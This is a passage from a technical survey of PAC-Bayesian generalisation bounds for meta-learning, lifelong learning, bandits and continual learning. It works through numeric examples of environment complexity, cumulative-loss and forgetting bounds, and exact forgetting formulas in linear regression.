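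Suppose the model has one weight and three sites have solutions of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2. With a fixed prior centred on zero, the task complexity term averages 12.5 per site. With $\sigma=10$ and a hyperposterior centred on 5, that average falls to about 0.5, most of which comes from the random draw of the centre. The environment complexity term is 1.95, counted once for all sites.

This saving becomes expensive in large models. The environment cost is

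$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma}+\frac d2\Big(\ln\sigma+\frac1\sigma-1\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. For $\sigma=10$ and a million weights, the second part is about 700,000 wherever the centre lies. Even in the square-root form, the group would need some 35 million sites to bring this part's contribution down to 0.1. With $\sigma=1$ the second part is zero, but moving the centre then costs ten times as much. Amit and Meir use the same construction for neural networks, and the formula they print for this cost is correct for a single parameter but omits the factor $d$ from the part that does not depend on the centre.

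Pentina and Lampert tested the method on land-mine detection in 29 regions, exam scores from 139 schools and 49 image-classification tasks, holding out some tasks as "future" ones. With enough observed tasks, it beat learning each task alone and roughly matched existing transfer methods. With $\sigma=1$, it needed many tasks to move the centre far enough, and $\sigma=10$ worked faster. The results support using the bound as a training objective, but not as a guarantee. For land mines, the model had ten weights and at most 20 observed regions, so with $\sigma=10$ and 95% confidence the bound's data-independent terms alone come to 2.4. These terms make the bound vacuous, but because they are constant, they do not change which solution minimises it.

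The same theorem covers shared features. Pentina and Lampert start from a hyperprior that makes all $k$-dimensional subspaces of the inputs equally likely, and concentrate the hyperposterior around one of them. The bound's environment term is then the same for every subspace. The learner looks for a subspace in which short weight vectors give a small training loss at all observed sites.

### Dependent tasks and drifting environments

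All these bounds assume that sites are drawn independently and from one fixed environment. *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (Pentina and Lampert, 2015) relaxes these two assumptions separately.

For dependent tasks from a fixed environment, the proof uses a graph that links every pair of dependent tasks, and divides the tasks into groups whose members are independent of each other. Suppose the cameras visit four neighbouring sites in each of 25 regions, and sites are dependent only within a region. Taking one site per region gives four groups of 25. The environment term in the bound then grows by a factor of $\sqrt4=2$, so 100 sites reduce it only as much as 25 independent sites would. If the people placing the cameras choose each site using all earlier results, every pair of sites may be dependent. The factor then becomes $\sqrt n$ for $n$ sites, and the environment term no longer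 shrinks as sites accumulate.

When the environment drifts, a single prior for all sites makes little sense. Pentina and Lampert instead propose learning a *transfer algorithm*, which produces this week's classifier from last week's sample and this week's. The hyperprior and hyperposterior become distributions over such algorithms. The tasks may change, but the expected error of each algorithm must be the same at every step, given what happened up to two steps earlier. In effect, this replaces the assumption that the sites come from a constant environment with the assumption that the changes between them do.

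Successive applications of the algorithm share a sample, so their errors are not independent. The proof therefore treats even-numbered and odd-numbered weeks separately. Within each set, the deviations from the expected error have mean zero given the past, so a version of Hoeffding's inequality applies. The bound has the same two kinds of penalty as before, with $n-1$ transitions in place of $n$ tasks.

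In a toy example, the data are points in the plane, and their distribution rotates by 30 degrees between tasks. Each transfer algorithm rotates the previous task's sample by a particular angle and trains on it together with the current sample. With 2 to 11 tasks of ten points each, choosing the angle by minimising the bound gave an average error of 14.2% on the next task, compared with 15.0% without transfer and 13.5% when always using the correct angle. Minimising the bound therefore gave about half the improvement that the correct angle did. Again the bound served only as an objective, because its constant terms alone exceed 1 at 95% confidence with 11 tasks.

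A steady rotation satisfies the constancy assumption exactly, but the camera group's move north might violate it. An algorithm that adapts last week's classifier could do well through thirty moves from forest to forest, then fail at the first move into snow. The engineer could not have predicted this failure from the first thirty moves, and the bound would no longer apply because the algorithm's expected error would have changed.

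*Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning* (Alquier, Mai and Pontil, 2016) assumes no distribution over tasks. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate feature map, uses these weights to draw a map at random for each new task, and then reduces each map's weight exponentially with its loss on that task. For $K$ maps, $T$ tasks and losses between 0 and 1, the learner's expected average loss exceeds that of the best single map in hindsight by at most $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$, plus a term for the learner's regret within each task. For a million maps and 100 tasks, the first term is 0.26.

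This guarantee covers only the tasks in the sequence, so an adversary could still choose a next task on which the learner does badly. But if the tasks come independently from one environment, the learner can pick one of its past draws at random, and the same bound holds in expectation for a new task. For finite classes and suitably curved losses such as squared error, the within-task part of the bound shrinks as $1/m$ even when the training error is not small. Comparing the maps requires evaluating each one on every task. For infinite sets of maps, Alquier and colleagues sample from the weights with a method that repeatedly revisits all the data so far, which they identify as the bottleneck.

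### Bandits and reinforcement learning

In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. The camera group would face one if each day it mounted a camera at one of five heights and learned only how well that height worked. *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) extends the 2014 construction to a sequence of such problems. The prior is a distribution over actions, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the average reward the learner can expect in a new task.

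The learner judges a height it rarely tried by dividing each reward by the probability with which it chose that height. A reward at a height chosen 2% of the time is multiplied by 50, which makes the estimate very noisy. Suppose the least likely height has a probability of 2%, each task lasts 1,000 rounds and the average task cost is 1. The task-level terms then lower the guaranteed reward by at least 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the classification bound, with the best $\lambda$, the same task cost would contribute 0.02. Flynn and colleagues also prove a version that caps the weights, which reduces the noise but biases the estimated reward downwards.

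The tasks are independent draws from one environment, but the data are not independent, because the learner chooses actions using what it learned from earlier tasks. Flynn and colleagues therefore assume that, for any prior and any number of rounds, the expected reward in later tasks is at least as high as in earlier ones. They expect this because the learner's choices keep improving, which is plausible for priors close to the one the learner is using. But a learner that settles on one height collects little information about the other four, which could make a different prior perform worse. The bound also contains a term for how strongly expected rewards depend on the particular data seen so far. This term is hard to compute, so evaluating the bound requires the further assumption that it vanishes as tasks accumulate. The term does not affect which hyperposterior is best. In the experiments,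 the algorithms beat a baseline that used no generalisation bound, although the settings with the best bounds did not earn the highest rewards.

In reinforcement learning, each action changes the state, so consecutive observations depend on each other even within a task. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) lists inequalities for martingales, mixing sequences and Markov chains that can replace those requiring independence. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a martingale bound to learn priors for systems that evolve over time. Its training objective adds regularisers that are not in the theorem, and some of its experiments weight the data more heavily than the theorem permits.

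*Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes EPIC, a learner that maintains a distribution over policies (rules for choosing actions) and updates it after every $N$ tasks. Each new task may come from a different distribution. The theorem assumes that each policy depends on earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor, and that successive policy distributions differ by a limited amount. It bounds the difference between expected and observed loss, averaged over the $K$ tasks already seen. These assumptions don't connect those tasks to the next one, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an unseen task.

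As the memory size $N$ grows, one term in the bound can fall because the learner makes fewer updates, while the other grows as $\sqrt N$. Zhang and colleagues found that $N=25$ worked well. With that value, 2,000 tasks and their suggested setting for the confidence level, the $\sqrt N$ term alone is about 58% of the largest possible total reward, which equals the task length.

The first term has the square root of $s_{\min}$ in its denominator, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability that any of the policy distributions gives to any event. The practical version of EPIC uses Gaussian distributions, which give some events probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so $s_{\min}$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem therefore does not explain why this version outperformed earlier methods on most of the simulated control tasks, over sequences of 1,000 or 2,000 tasks.

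## PAC-Bayes proofs for tasks in a given order

The engineer needs an environment only to draw conclusions about sites the group has not visited. For the sites in the sequence itself, the tasks may come from anywhere and in any order. Instead of a hyperprior, the learner uses a simpler rule, taking the posterior from each task as the prior for the next. In week 1 it starts from a fixed prior $Q_0$ and ends with a posterior $Q_1$. In week 2 it starts from $Q_1$ and ends with $Q_2$, and so on.

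### Why last week's posterior is a valid prior

The lookup table of training photographs showed how a prior chosen with the training data can break the bound. $Q_1$ is also learned from data, but that data is forest photographs, and the week 2 bound concerns the marsh. McAllester's proof only requires a prior that would be the same whichever marsh sample the group collected, and $Q_1$ meets this condition because the learner fixed it before the cameras moved. Even a lookup table of forest photographs would be a valid prior for the marsh, though its high training error on the marsh photographs would show that it was a poor one.

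The group may also choose the marsh based on how $Q_1$ performed, as long as the photographs are then independent draws from that site. But if the engineer retunes the forest training after looking at the marsh photographs, $Q_1$ depends on the marsh sample and the guarantee no longer holds.

The complexity term in week $t$ is now $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|Q_{t-1})$, which measures how far one week of training moved the posterior. Suppose the posteriors are Gaussians of width 1 whose centre moves by 3 in the same direction every week. Each week's term is 4.5, and the terms add up to 54 over twelve weeks. A single bound for week 12 that starts from $Q_0$ would have a term of 648, because the centre has moved by 36. The terms are larger when the posteriors are narrow. If both Gaussians have a width of 0.1, a move of 3 gives a term of 450. If $Q_1$ gives a set of classifiers zero probability, no later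 posterior can give that set positive probability without making one of the terms infinite.

For the forest sample the prior is still $Q_0$, so the chain does not make the forest bound any cheaper.

### Online PAC-Bayes

The chain comes from online learning, where data arrive one observation at a time and may depend on each other. Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, allow a different prior $P_i$ for each observation $z_i$, provided that it depends only on earlier observations and gives zero probability wherever $P_{i-1}$ did. For losses between 0 and 1 and a fixed $\lambda>0$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every sequence of posteriors $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ satisfies

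$$\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_i}\big[\mathbb E[\ell(h,z_i)\mid\text{past}]\big]\le\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_i}[\ell(h,z_i)]+\frac1\lambda\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P_i)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)+\frac{\lambda n}{2}.$$

The theorem makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. Given the past, $P_i$ is fixed and only $z_i$ is random, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the expected exponential of $\lambda$ times the difference between expected and actual loss to $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. This holds at every step whatever happened before, so the expected product of these exponentials over all $n$ steps is at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8}$. Markov's inequality and the change from prior to posterior then give the bound. The last term from this argument is $\lambda n/8$, a quarter of the published term.

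The left-hand side conditions on the past because the observations need not share a distribution. It sums the loss each $Q_i$ would have on a fresh draw of $z_i$, given the earlier observations. A low value means that the learner did not overfit the observation it had just used, but $Q_i$ may still do poorly on observation $i+1$.

To measure that, Haddouche and Guedj set each posterior equal to its prior, so the learner predicts every observation before training on it. All the divergences are then zero, and with the best $\lambda$ the average gap is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. For a year of 520,000 photographs and 95% confidence, the gap is 0.17 percentage points, regardless of the model's size. The engineer only has to record the classifier's error on each photograph before training on it. The result covers the changing classifier's average performance over the year, including its mistakes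 on the first photographs from each new site.

The theorem also suggests training the learner by choosing each posterior to minimise the loss on the new observation plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_{i-1})/\lambda$. The solution is called a *Gibbs posterior*. To compute it, the learner multiplies the previous probability of every classifier $h$ by $e^{-\lambda\ell(h,z_i)}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose classifiers A and B start with equal probability and $\lambda=0.5$. A makes 3 mistakes in the forest and 9 in the marsh, while B makes 8 and 2. After the forest, A is about 12 times as probable as B. After the marsh, B is about 2.7 times as probable as A, because B has made 10 mistakes in total and A has made 12. Visiting the marsh first would have led to the same final probabilities.

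As Haddouche and Guedj point out, updating step by step therefore gives the same Gibbs posterior as training on all the data at once. The discarded photographs keep their full influence on the posterior. But the learner has to store the distribution exactly, which for a general class means storing a number for every classifier, so the lower bound on memory still applies. Practical methods usually store a Gaussian approximation instead. Each update then loses some information about earlier tasks, and the order of the tasks affects the result.

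### Confidence lost along the chain

Suppose the cameras stay in the forest for ten weeks and collect 10,000 photographs each week. The bound on $Q_{10}$ with $Q_9$ as prior uses only the last 10,000. Even if the final week changes nothing and the divergence is zero, the gap is about 0.012. One classifier fixed in advance and tested on all 100,000 photographs would have a gap of 0.004. The engineer could use all the photographs with $Q_0$ as prior, but the divergence would then cover all ten weeks of movement. If that divergence is 500, the gap is 0.05.

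*Recursive PAC-Bayes* avoids this loss by writing the risk of the new posterior as

$$R(Q_t)=\big[R(Q_t)-\gamma R(Q_{t-1})\big]+\gamma R(Q_{t-1}),$$

with $\gamma$ usually between 0 and 1. The bracket is an excess loss, and the engineer bounds it with $Q_{t-1}$ as the prior, using the photographs from week $t$ onwards. $R(Q_{t-1})$ is the same kind of quantity as $R(Q_t)$, so the engineer can split it in the same way, and so on back to $Q_1$. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound with $Q_0$ as prior covers $Q_1$. This bound can use all ten weeks of photographs, because a posterior may depend on any part of the sample.

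With $\gamma=\frac12$, each step back halves the weight of the earlier bound. If the bound on the risk of $Q_1$ is 12%, it adds only $12/2^9\approx0.02$ percentage points to the bound for $Q_{10}$. The rest of the bound comes from the excess losses, which are often easier to estimate than the risk itself. Suppose the old classifier is wrong on 6% of photographs and the new one on 4%, all of which the old one also gets wrong. The new classifier's loss has a standard deviation of 0.20 per photograph. Its loss minus half the old one's has a standard deviation of 0.12, so the same number of photographs gives a more precise estimate of its mean. The proof uses an inequality that takes this smaller spread into account. The engineer must choose $\gamma$ without looking at the photographs used to estimate the excess loss.

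For this procedure, the group can keep the old posteriors instead of the old photographs, test each posterior on every new batch and add the results to a running tally.

If the cameras move to the marsh in week 2, the decomposition still holds, but $R(Q_1)$ is now the marsh risk of the forest posterior. The 10,000 forest photographs cannot narrow the interval for that risk, even if they produced a good prior. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* therefore gives the group a narrower interval from earlier photographs only during a long stay at one site.

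### A bound on cumulative loss

One could apply the online theorem to tasks by treating each week's average loss as a single observation. With an average divergence of 100 and the best $\lambda$, the gap would be about 7, which is vacuous. Friedman and Meir call the online theorem pessimistic for this purpose because it allows every example to be adversarial. Their own bound uses the fact that the $m$ examples within each task are independent.

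This changes one step of the proof. The average of $m$ independent losses varies much less than a single loss, so the limit on the expected exponential drops from $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ to $e^{\lambda^2/8m}$. With $Q_{t-1}$ as the prior for week $t$, the rest of the argument gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T R_t(Q_t)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat R_t(Q_t)+\frac{1}{\lambda T}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|Q_{t-1})+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{8m}.$$

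The left-hand side is the cumulative loss divided by $T$. The first bound in Friedman and Meir's paper on cumulative loss has this form, with a larger constant in the last term, and covers any learning algorithm. To their knowledge, their results give the first general upper bound on *learning plasticity*, a continual learner's ability to keep learning new tasks.

For 52 weeks of 10,000 photographs, an average divergence of 100 and 95% confidence, the best $\lambda$ is about 2,830, and the gap is at most 0.071. If the average training error is 4%, the average risk is therefore at most 11.1%. Bounding each week separately, with a failure probability of $0.05/52$, would give a gap of 0.073, so the joint bound is only slightly tighter. The difference is larger when the posterior stays close to the prior. With an average divergence of 1, the joint bound gives 0.007 and the separate bounds give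 0.020, because the joint bound includes the confidence term once for all 52 weeks instead of once per week. However, the joint bound limits only the average risk, so one week's risk could be very high if the others are low, while the separate bounds limit the risk in every week.

For a fixed number of examples per task, the gap does not vanish as tasks accumulate. No choice of $\lambda$ brings it below $\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}/2m}$, where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average weekly divergence. Friedman and Meir wanted a bound that converges as the sequence gets longer, and their main theorem divides the average divergence by $\sqrt T$. This corresponds to setting $\lambda=\sqrt T$ in the formula above, which makes the last term $\sqrt T/8m$. The number of examples per task must therefore grow faster than $\sqrt T$ for the gap to disappear. They give the condition as $m>\sqrt T/2$.

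For a model retrained daily for a year, that means at least ten examples a day. This minimum is weak, because with ten examples $\sqrt T/8m$ alone is 0.24, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 240 examples a day. The divergences add a further penalty. For the camera group, $\lambda=\sqrt{52}\approx7.2$, so an average divergence of 100 adds 13.9, and even an average of 1 adds 0.14. As with the 2014 bound for unseen tasks, the engineer would do better to pick $\lambda$ from a list fixed in advance.

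Friedman and Meir also derive an oracle bound for Gibbs posteriors. The Gibbs posterior $Q_t$ minimises $\hat R_t(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_{t-1})/\lambda$. Keeping last week's posterior would have cost no divergence, so the minimum is at most $\hat R_t(Q_{t-1})$. Putting this into the cumulative-loss bound removes every divergence and leaves the loss of last week's posterior on this week's sample. As data accumulate, $Q_{t-1}$ concentrates around $h^*_{1:t-1}$, the classifier with the lowest total risk on all earlier tasks. In the limit of many tasks and many examples per task, the average cumulative loss is therefore at most the average of

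$$R_t(h^*_{1:t-1}).$$

In other words, learning the current task leaves the learner no worse off than keeping the best classifier for the past. This guarantee is modest because, with unlimited examples, one would hope to approach the best classifier for the current task. The proof also assumes that the total risk has a single lowest point. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. Friedman and Meir suggest that a finite number of lowest points might be enough.

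The oracle bound is more useful for comparing sequences. Under varied assumptions, the best classifier for the previous task alone, $h^*_{t-1}$, can replace $h^*_{1:t-1}$ wherever it does better. Suppose a small model can reach 4% error in the forest or in the marsh, but the best classifier for either site has 30% error at the other, and the best compromise has 15% at both. If the cameras alternate between the sites, the bound is about 15%. If they spend the first half of a long sequence in the forest and the rest in the marsh, the 30% applies to only one week and the bound approaches 4%. With a larger model that reaches 4% at both sites, the order makes no difference. For an environment that changes gradually, Friedman and Meir's bound includes an extra term proportional to the size of each change.

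### A bound on old-task loss

Cumulative loss never asks how the week 2 posterior performs back in the forest. For this, Friedman and Meir use the part of the PAC-Bayes proof that moves from prior to posterior, called *change of measure*. For any function $f$ of a classifier and any posterior $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[f(h)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_1)+\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_1}\big[e^{f(h)}\big].$$

In McAllester's setting, $f$ compares the risk and the empirical risk on the same task, but the inequality does not require this. One can instead compare the risk in the forest with the training loss in the marsh,

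$$f(h)=\lambda\big(R_1(h)-\hat R_2(h)\big)=\lambda\big(R_1(h)-R_2(h)\big)+\lambda\big(R_2(h)-\hat R_2(h)\big).$$

The difference $R_2(h)-\hat R_2(h)$ is the usual gap for the marsh sample. Because $Q_1$ does not depend on that sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap's contribution to the expected exponential to a factor of $e^{\lambda^2/8m}$. The difference $R_1(h)-R_2(h)$ does not depend on the sample at all, so it stays as it is. Markov's inequality adds $\ln(1/\delta)$, and dividing by $\lambda$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

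$$R_1(Q)\le\hat R_2(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_1)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8m}+\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_1}\Big[e^{\lambda(R_1(h)-R_2(h))}\Big].$$

With several old tasks, the average of their risks replaces $R_1$, and the latest posterior before the new task replaces $Q_1$. This gives a bound on the old-task loss. Subtracting the risk each old task had when it was first learned, or a lower bound on that risk computed from the errors recorded then, turns it into a bound on forgetting.

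All the terms except the last would also appear in a bound on the marsh risk. The last is the *disagreement term*, which measures how differently the prior's classifiers perform on the two tasks. Unlike the discrepancy in the bound for several small learners, it takes the labels into account. But it contains $R_1(h)$, the true forest risk, for every classifier to which $Q_1$ gives any probability. The learner can estimate $R_2(h)$ from the marsh photographs, but it cannot estimate $R_1(h)$ once the forest photographs are gone.

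Suppose the group has only 1,000 labelled marsh photographs, the divergence is 5 and $\delta=0.05$. The best $\lambda$ for the computable terms is $\sqrt{8\cdot1{,}000\cdot(5+3)}\approx253$, and these terms add 0.063 to the marsh training loss. Now let 1% of the probability under $Q_1$ belong to classifiers whose error is 0.5 higher in the forest than in the marsh, while the rest do equally well at both. The mean difference is 0.005, but the disagreement term is

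$$\frac{1}{253}\ln\big(0.99+0.01\,e^{126.5}\big)\approx\frac{126.5-4.6}{253}\approx0.48.$$

With a marsh training error of 4%, the bound on the forest risk is about 58%. Changing $\lambda$ hardly helps, because the added terms always sum to at least 0.54.

The forgetting that this inequality allows can actually happen. Moving the whole posterior onto the bad 1% of classifiers takes a divergence of $\ln100\approx4.6$, less than the 5 that training used. These classifiers may work well in the marsh, so the marsh data would not steer the learner away from them. With a divergence of 1, the posterior could put at most about 36% of its probability on them. Staying close to the old posterior therefore limits forgetting, but the limit depends on how many classifiers near the old posterior fail at the old task.

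The disagreement term depends on $Q_1$, $\lambda$ and the two tasks, but not on the new posterior $Q$. Minimising the bound over $Q$ therefore means minimising the marsh training loss plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_1)/\lambda$, just as for a bound on the marsh risk. Two posteriors with the same marsh training loss and the same divergence from $Q_1$ get the same bound, even if one puts most of its weight on classifiers that fail in the forest and the other puts almost none there.

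The engineer could try to estimate the term without keeping photographs by drawing 1,000 classifiers from $Q_1$ in week 1, recording their forest errors and testing them again in the marsh. This works if the differences between the two errors are small and regular. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the term equals their mean plus $\lambda/2$ times their variance, so with $\lambda=253$ a standard deviation of 0.02 adds 0.05 and one of 0.05 adds 0.32. But rare classifiers can dominate an exponential average. If one in ten billion classifiers has a difference of 0.5 and the rest have none, the term is still 0.41 at this $\lambda$, and 1,000 draws would almost certainly miss those classifiers.

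### Gibbs posteriors and correlated tasks

For Gibbs posteriors, Friedman and Meir replace the disagreement term with a condition on how the losses of different tasks vary together. Let $Q_T$ be the Gibbs posterior after $T$ tasks, with the same $\lambda$ for each. It multiplies the original probability of each classifier by

$$w(h)=\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^T\hat R_t(h)\Big).$$

$Q_T$ minimises the sum of the training losses plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0)/\lambda$, so this total is no larger than it is under the untrained prior $Q_0$. This alone is of little use for a particular old task, because the resulting limit on that task's loss grows with every new task. If the prior has a loss of 50% on each of 52 tasks, the total may be as high as 26, and the forest loss could account for far more than its share.

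The growth disappears when the task losses are positively correlated, that is, when classifiers that do well on some tasks tend to do well on the others. The definition of $Q_T$ shows why, because it implies

$$R_1(Q_T)=R_1(Q_0)+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{h\sim Q_0}\big(R_1(h),w(h)\big)}{\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_0}[w(h)]}.$$

A classifier with low training losses has a large $w(h)$. If such classifiers also tend to have a low forest risk, the covariance is negative and the forest loss cannot exceed that of the prior, however many tasks follow. Without this correlation, the forest loss can rise above the prior's. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to two classifiers, one perfect in the forest and always wrong in the marsh, the other always wrong in the forest and perfect in the marsh. After one forest task and 51 marsh tasks, the second classifier has nearly all the probability, and the forest loss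 has risen from the prior's 50% to almost 100%.

The average training loss over all $T$ tasks needs no such condition, because $w(h)$ always gives more weight to classifiers with a low average. The correlation matters when the engineer wants to protect one particular site. Friedman and Meir's theorem also requires the same $\lambda$ for every task, so it does not cover a learner that gives recent weeks more weight.

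In its basic form, the result guarantees only that the old-task loss will be roughly no higher than the loss of the untrained prior. For a network with random weights and balanced yes-or-no labels, that is about 50%, the same as guessing. Positive correlation prevents the old-task loss from rising above this level, but a useful classifier needs a much lower loss.

Stronger correlation lowers the guaranteed bound on the error, as Friedman and Meir show in their appendix. Suppose half the prior's classifiers do well at the later sites and half do badly, and the average forest error over both halves is 30%. After many later tasks, nearly all the probability lies on the half that does well there. The later tasks have then left the forest error unchanged if that half averages 30% on the forest, cut it by 10 percentage points if it averages 20%, and cut it by 20 points if it averages 10%. The benefit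 depends on the size of the covariance, so a condition that fixes only the sign doesn't determine how large the benefit is.

Even a strong correlation under the untrained prior does not prevent forgetting. Forgetting is measured from $Q_1$, the posterior after the forest. Applying the same formula from there, with $w(h)$ covering only the later tasks, shows that the forest risk rises exactly when the covariance under $Q_1$ is positive. Suppose 99% of the prior's classifiers guess at random everywhere. Half of the remaining 1% have errors of 4% in the forest and 20% in the marsh, and the other half have 8% and 5%. Across the whole prior, classifiers that do well in the forest also tend to do well in the marsh. But if $Q_1$ consists of equal parts of the two good groups, its forest risk is 6%, and training on the marsh with $\lambda=50$ moves almost all the probability to the group with 8%.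 The forest risk rises by almost two percentage points, although it stays far below the prior's 50%.

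## Exact formulas and algorithm-specific bounds as a check

The bounds on old-task loss contain terms that nobody can compute without the old data, so it is hard to tell how much of a large bound reflects real forgetting and how much comes from looseness in the proof. In linear regression, one can calculate the forgetting itself and compare it with the bound.

### Learning as projection

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, train a linear model on one task after another, each time running gradient descent until the model fits the current examples exactly. They assume that some weight vector $w^*$, of length at most 1, fits every task. Each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so its solutions form a line, a plane or a larger flat set through $w^*$. Gradient descent ends at the solution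 nearest to where it started. Learning task $t$ is therefore an orthogonal projection,

$$w_t-w^*=P_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^*),$$

where $P_t$ removes the part of the error that task $t$'s examples can detect and leaves the rest alone. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the weights never move away from $w^*$. The predictions on an old task can still get worse.

Suppose the model has two weights and $w^*=(1,0)$. The forest task is a single example with input $(0,1)$ and label 0, which the starting weights $(0,0)$ already fit. The marsh example has input $(\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$, at an angle $\theta$ to the forest input, and label $\sin\theta$. The nearest weights that fit it are $(\sin^2\theta,\ \sin\theta\cos\theta)$. For the forest input, the model now predicts $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ instead of 0, a squared error of

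$$\sin^2\theta\,\cos^2\theta.$$

At 0° the two tasks are identical and nothing changes. At 90° the marsh example affects only the first weight, and the forest example depends only on the second. The error is 0.03 at 10° and at 80°, and peaks at 0.25 at 45°. For tasks with more examples, Evron and colleagues prove that two tasks are safe from forgetting, whatever their labels, exactly when every principal angle between their inputs is 0° or 90°. (Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to planes and larger subspaces.)

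The weights move a distance of $\sin\theta$, which is largest at 90°, where the model forgets nothing. If the posteriors were Gaussians of fixed width centred on these weights, the divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound would be proportional to $\sin^2\theta$, so it would also be largest at 90°. The divergence depends only on how far the weights move, whereas forgetting also depends on the direction.

Repeating the tasks changes which angle is worst. After $k$ alternating steps, the forest error is $\cos^{2(k-1)}\theta\,\sin^2\theta$. After 20 steps, this is about $10^{-6}$ at 45° but 0.017 at 10°. Slow convergence of the weights need not mean much forgetting. At 1°, the weights have hardly approached $w^*$ after 20 steps, with a squared distance of 0.994, yet the forest error is only 0.0003.

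### Sequences that forget almost everything

With more tasks, forgetting can be nearly total. Let 900 tasks share the forest's solution line, and let the solution lines of the next 90 tasks turn by one degree each, until the last is perpendicular to the forest line. Each turn multiplies the error vector's length by $\cos1°$, so its squared length is 0.97 at the end. The vector is now perpendicular to the forest line, so the error on each of the first 900 tasks is 0.97. The average over the 990 tasks is 0.93, although $w^*$ fits all of them. Evron and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that the worst case approaches 1, the largest possible value, as the sequence gets longer.

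Every task in this sequence has zero loss just after the model learns it, and no step moves the weights by more than 0.02. So a learner can have a very low bound on cumulative loss, with small divergences from week to week, and still forget nearly everything.

Forgetting fades when tasks recur. If each task is drawn at random from a fixed collection, Evron and colleagues bound the expected forgetting after $k$ tasks by $9(d-\bar r)/k$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $\bar r$ is the average number of independent examples per task. This bound is of little use for large models because it grows with $d$. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, list later bounds that do not depend on $d$. Their rates improved from $k^{-1/4}$ to $k^{-3/4}$ and then to $1/k$. For 10,000 tasks, ignoring constants, these are 0.1, 0.001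 and 0.0001. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) proves that no algorithm can beat $1/k$ in the worst case under random ordering, because some tasks may not have appeared yet.

Schliserman and Koren prove the $1/k$ rate for a wider range of step sizes, and nearly the same rate for other smooth convex losses. The bound for these other losses has a leading constant of 1,056 and a cubed logarithm. If the curvature limit and the initial distance to the solution are both 1, it falls below the trivial value of one half only after almost 11 million steps. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the projection analysis to classification with deep networks, but still measures forgetting on the training examples.

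### Expected risk with random inputs

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, calculate the risk on new data. Each task has its own true weights $w_t^*$ and $n$ training examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, and the model has $p>n$ weights. The risk on noise-free data is then $\|w-w_t^*\|^2$. On each task, the learner again moves to the nearest weights that fit the training data exactly. On average, $n$ random directions capture a fraction $n/p$ of a vector's squared length, so each projection leaves a fraction $r=1-n/p$ of that squared length.

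Starting from zero weights, the expected risk after the first task is $r\|w_1^*\|^2$. The second task multiplies this by $r$ again, but also pulls the model towards $w_2^*$, which adds $(1-r)\|w_2^*-w_1^*\|^2$. Without label noise, the expected forgetting is therefore

$$(1-r)\|w_2^*-w_1^*\|^2-r(1-r)\|w_1^*\|^2.$$

With 1,000 weights, 200 examples per task and true weights of length 1, $r$ is 0.8. If the two tasks are identical, forgetting is $-0.16$, because the second sample improves the model on the first task. Forgetting is 0.24 if the true weights are perpendicular and 0.64 if they are opposite. Label noise adds a positive term.

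In this model more similar tasks always cause less forgetting, whereas in the plane example forgetting peaks at an intermediate angle. The two results are compatible because Lin and colleagues vary the true weights, while Evron and colleagues vary the inputs. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) derives an exact formula for worst-case forgetting in another two-task model, where intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting only if the model has enough surplus weights.

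Lin and colleagues note that forgetting tends to zero as the model grows. With a fixed number of examples, however, a very large model also learns little. A model with 20,000 weights and 200 examples per task has forgetting of only 0.01 when the tasks' true weights are perpendicular, but its risk on the first task was already 0.99, compared with 1 for a model whose weights are all zero.

Their results on task order need similar care. For four or six tasks in two equally common categories, they prove that alternating between the categories minimises forgetting. With $r=0.5$ and perpendicular true weights of length 1, the formulas give:

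| Order | Average risk just after learning | Average forgetting | Average risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.64 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

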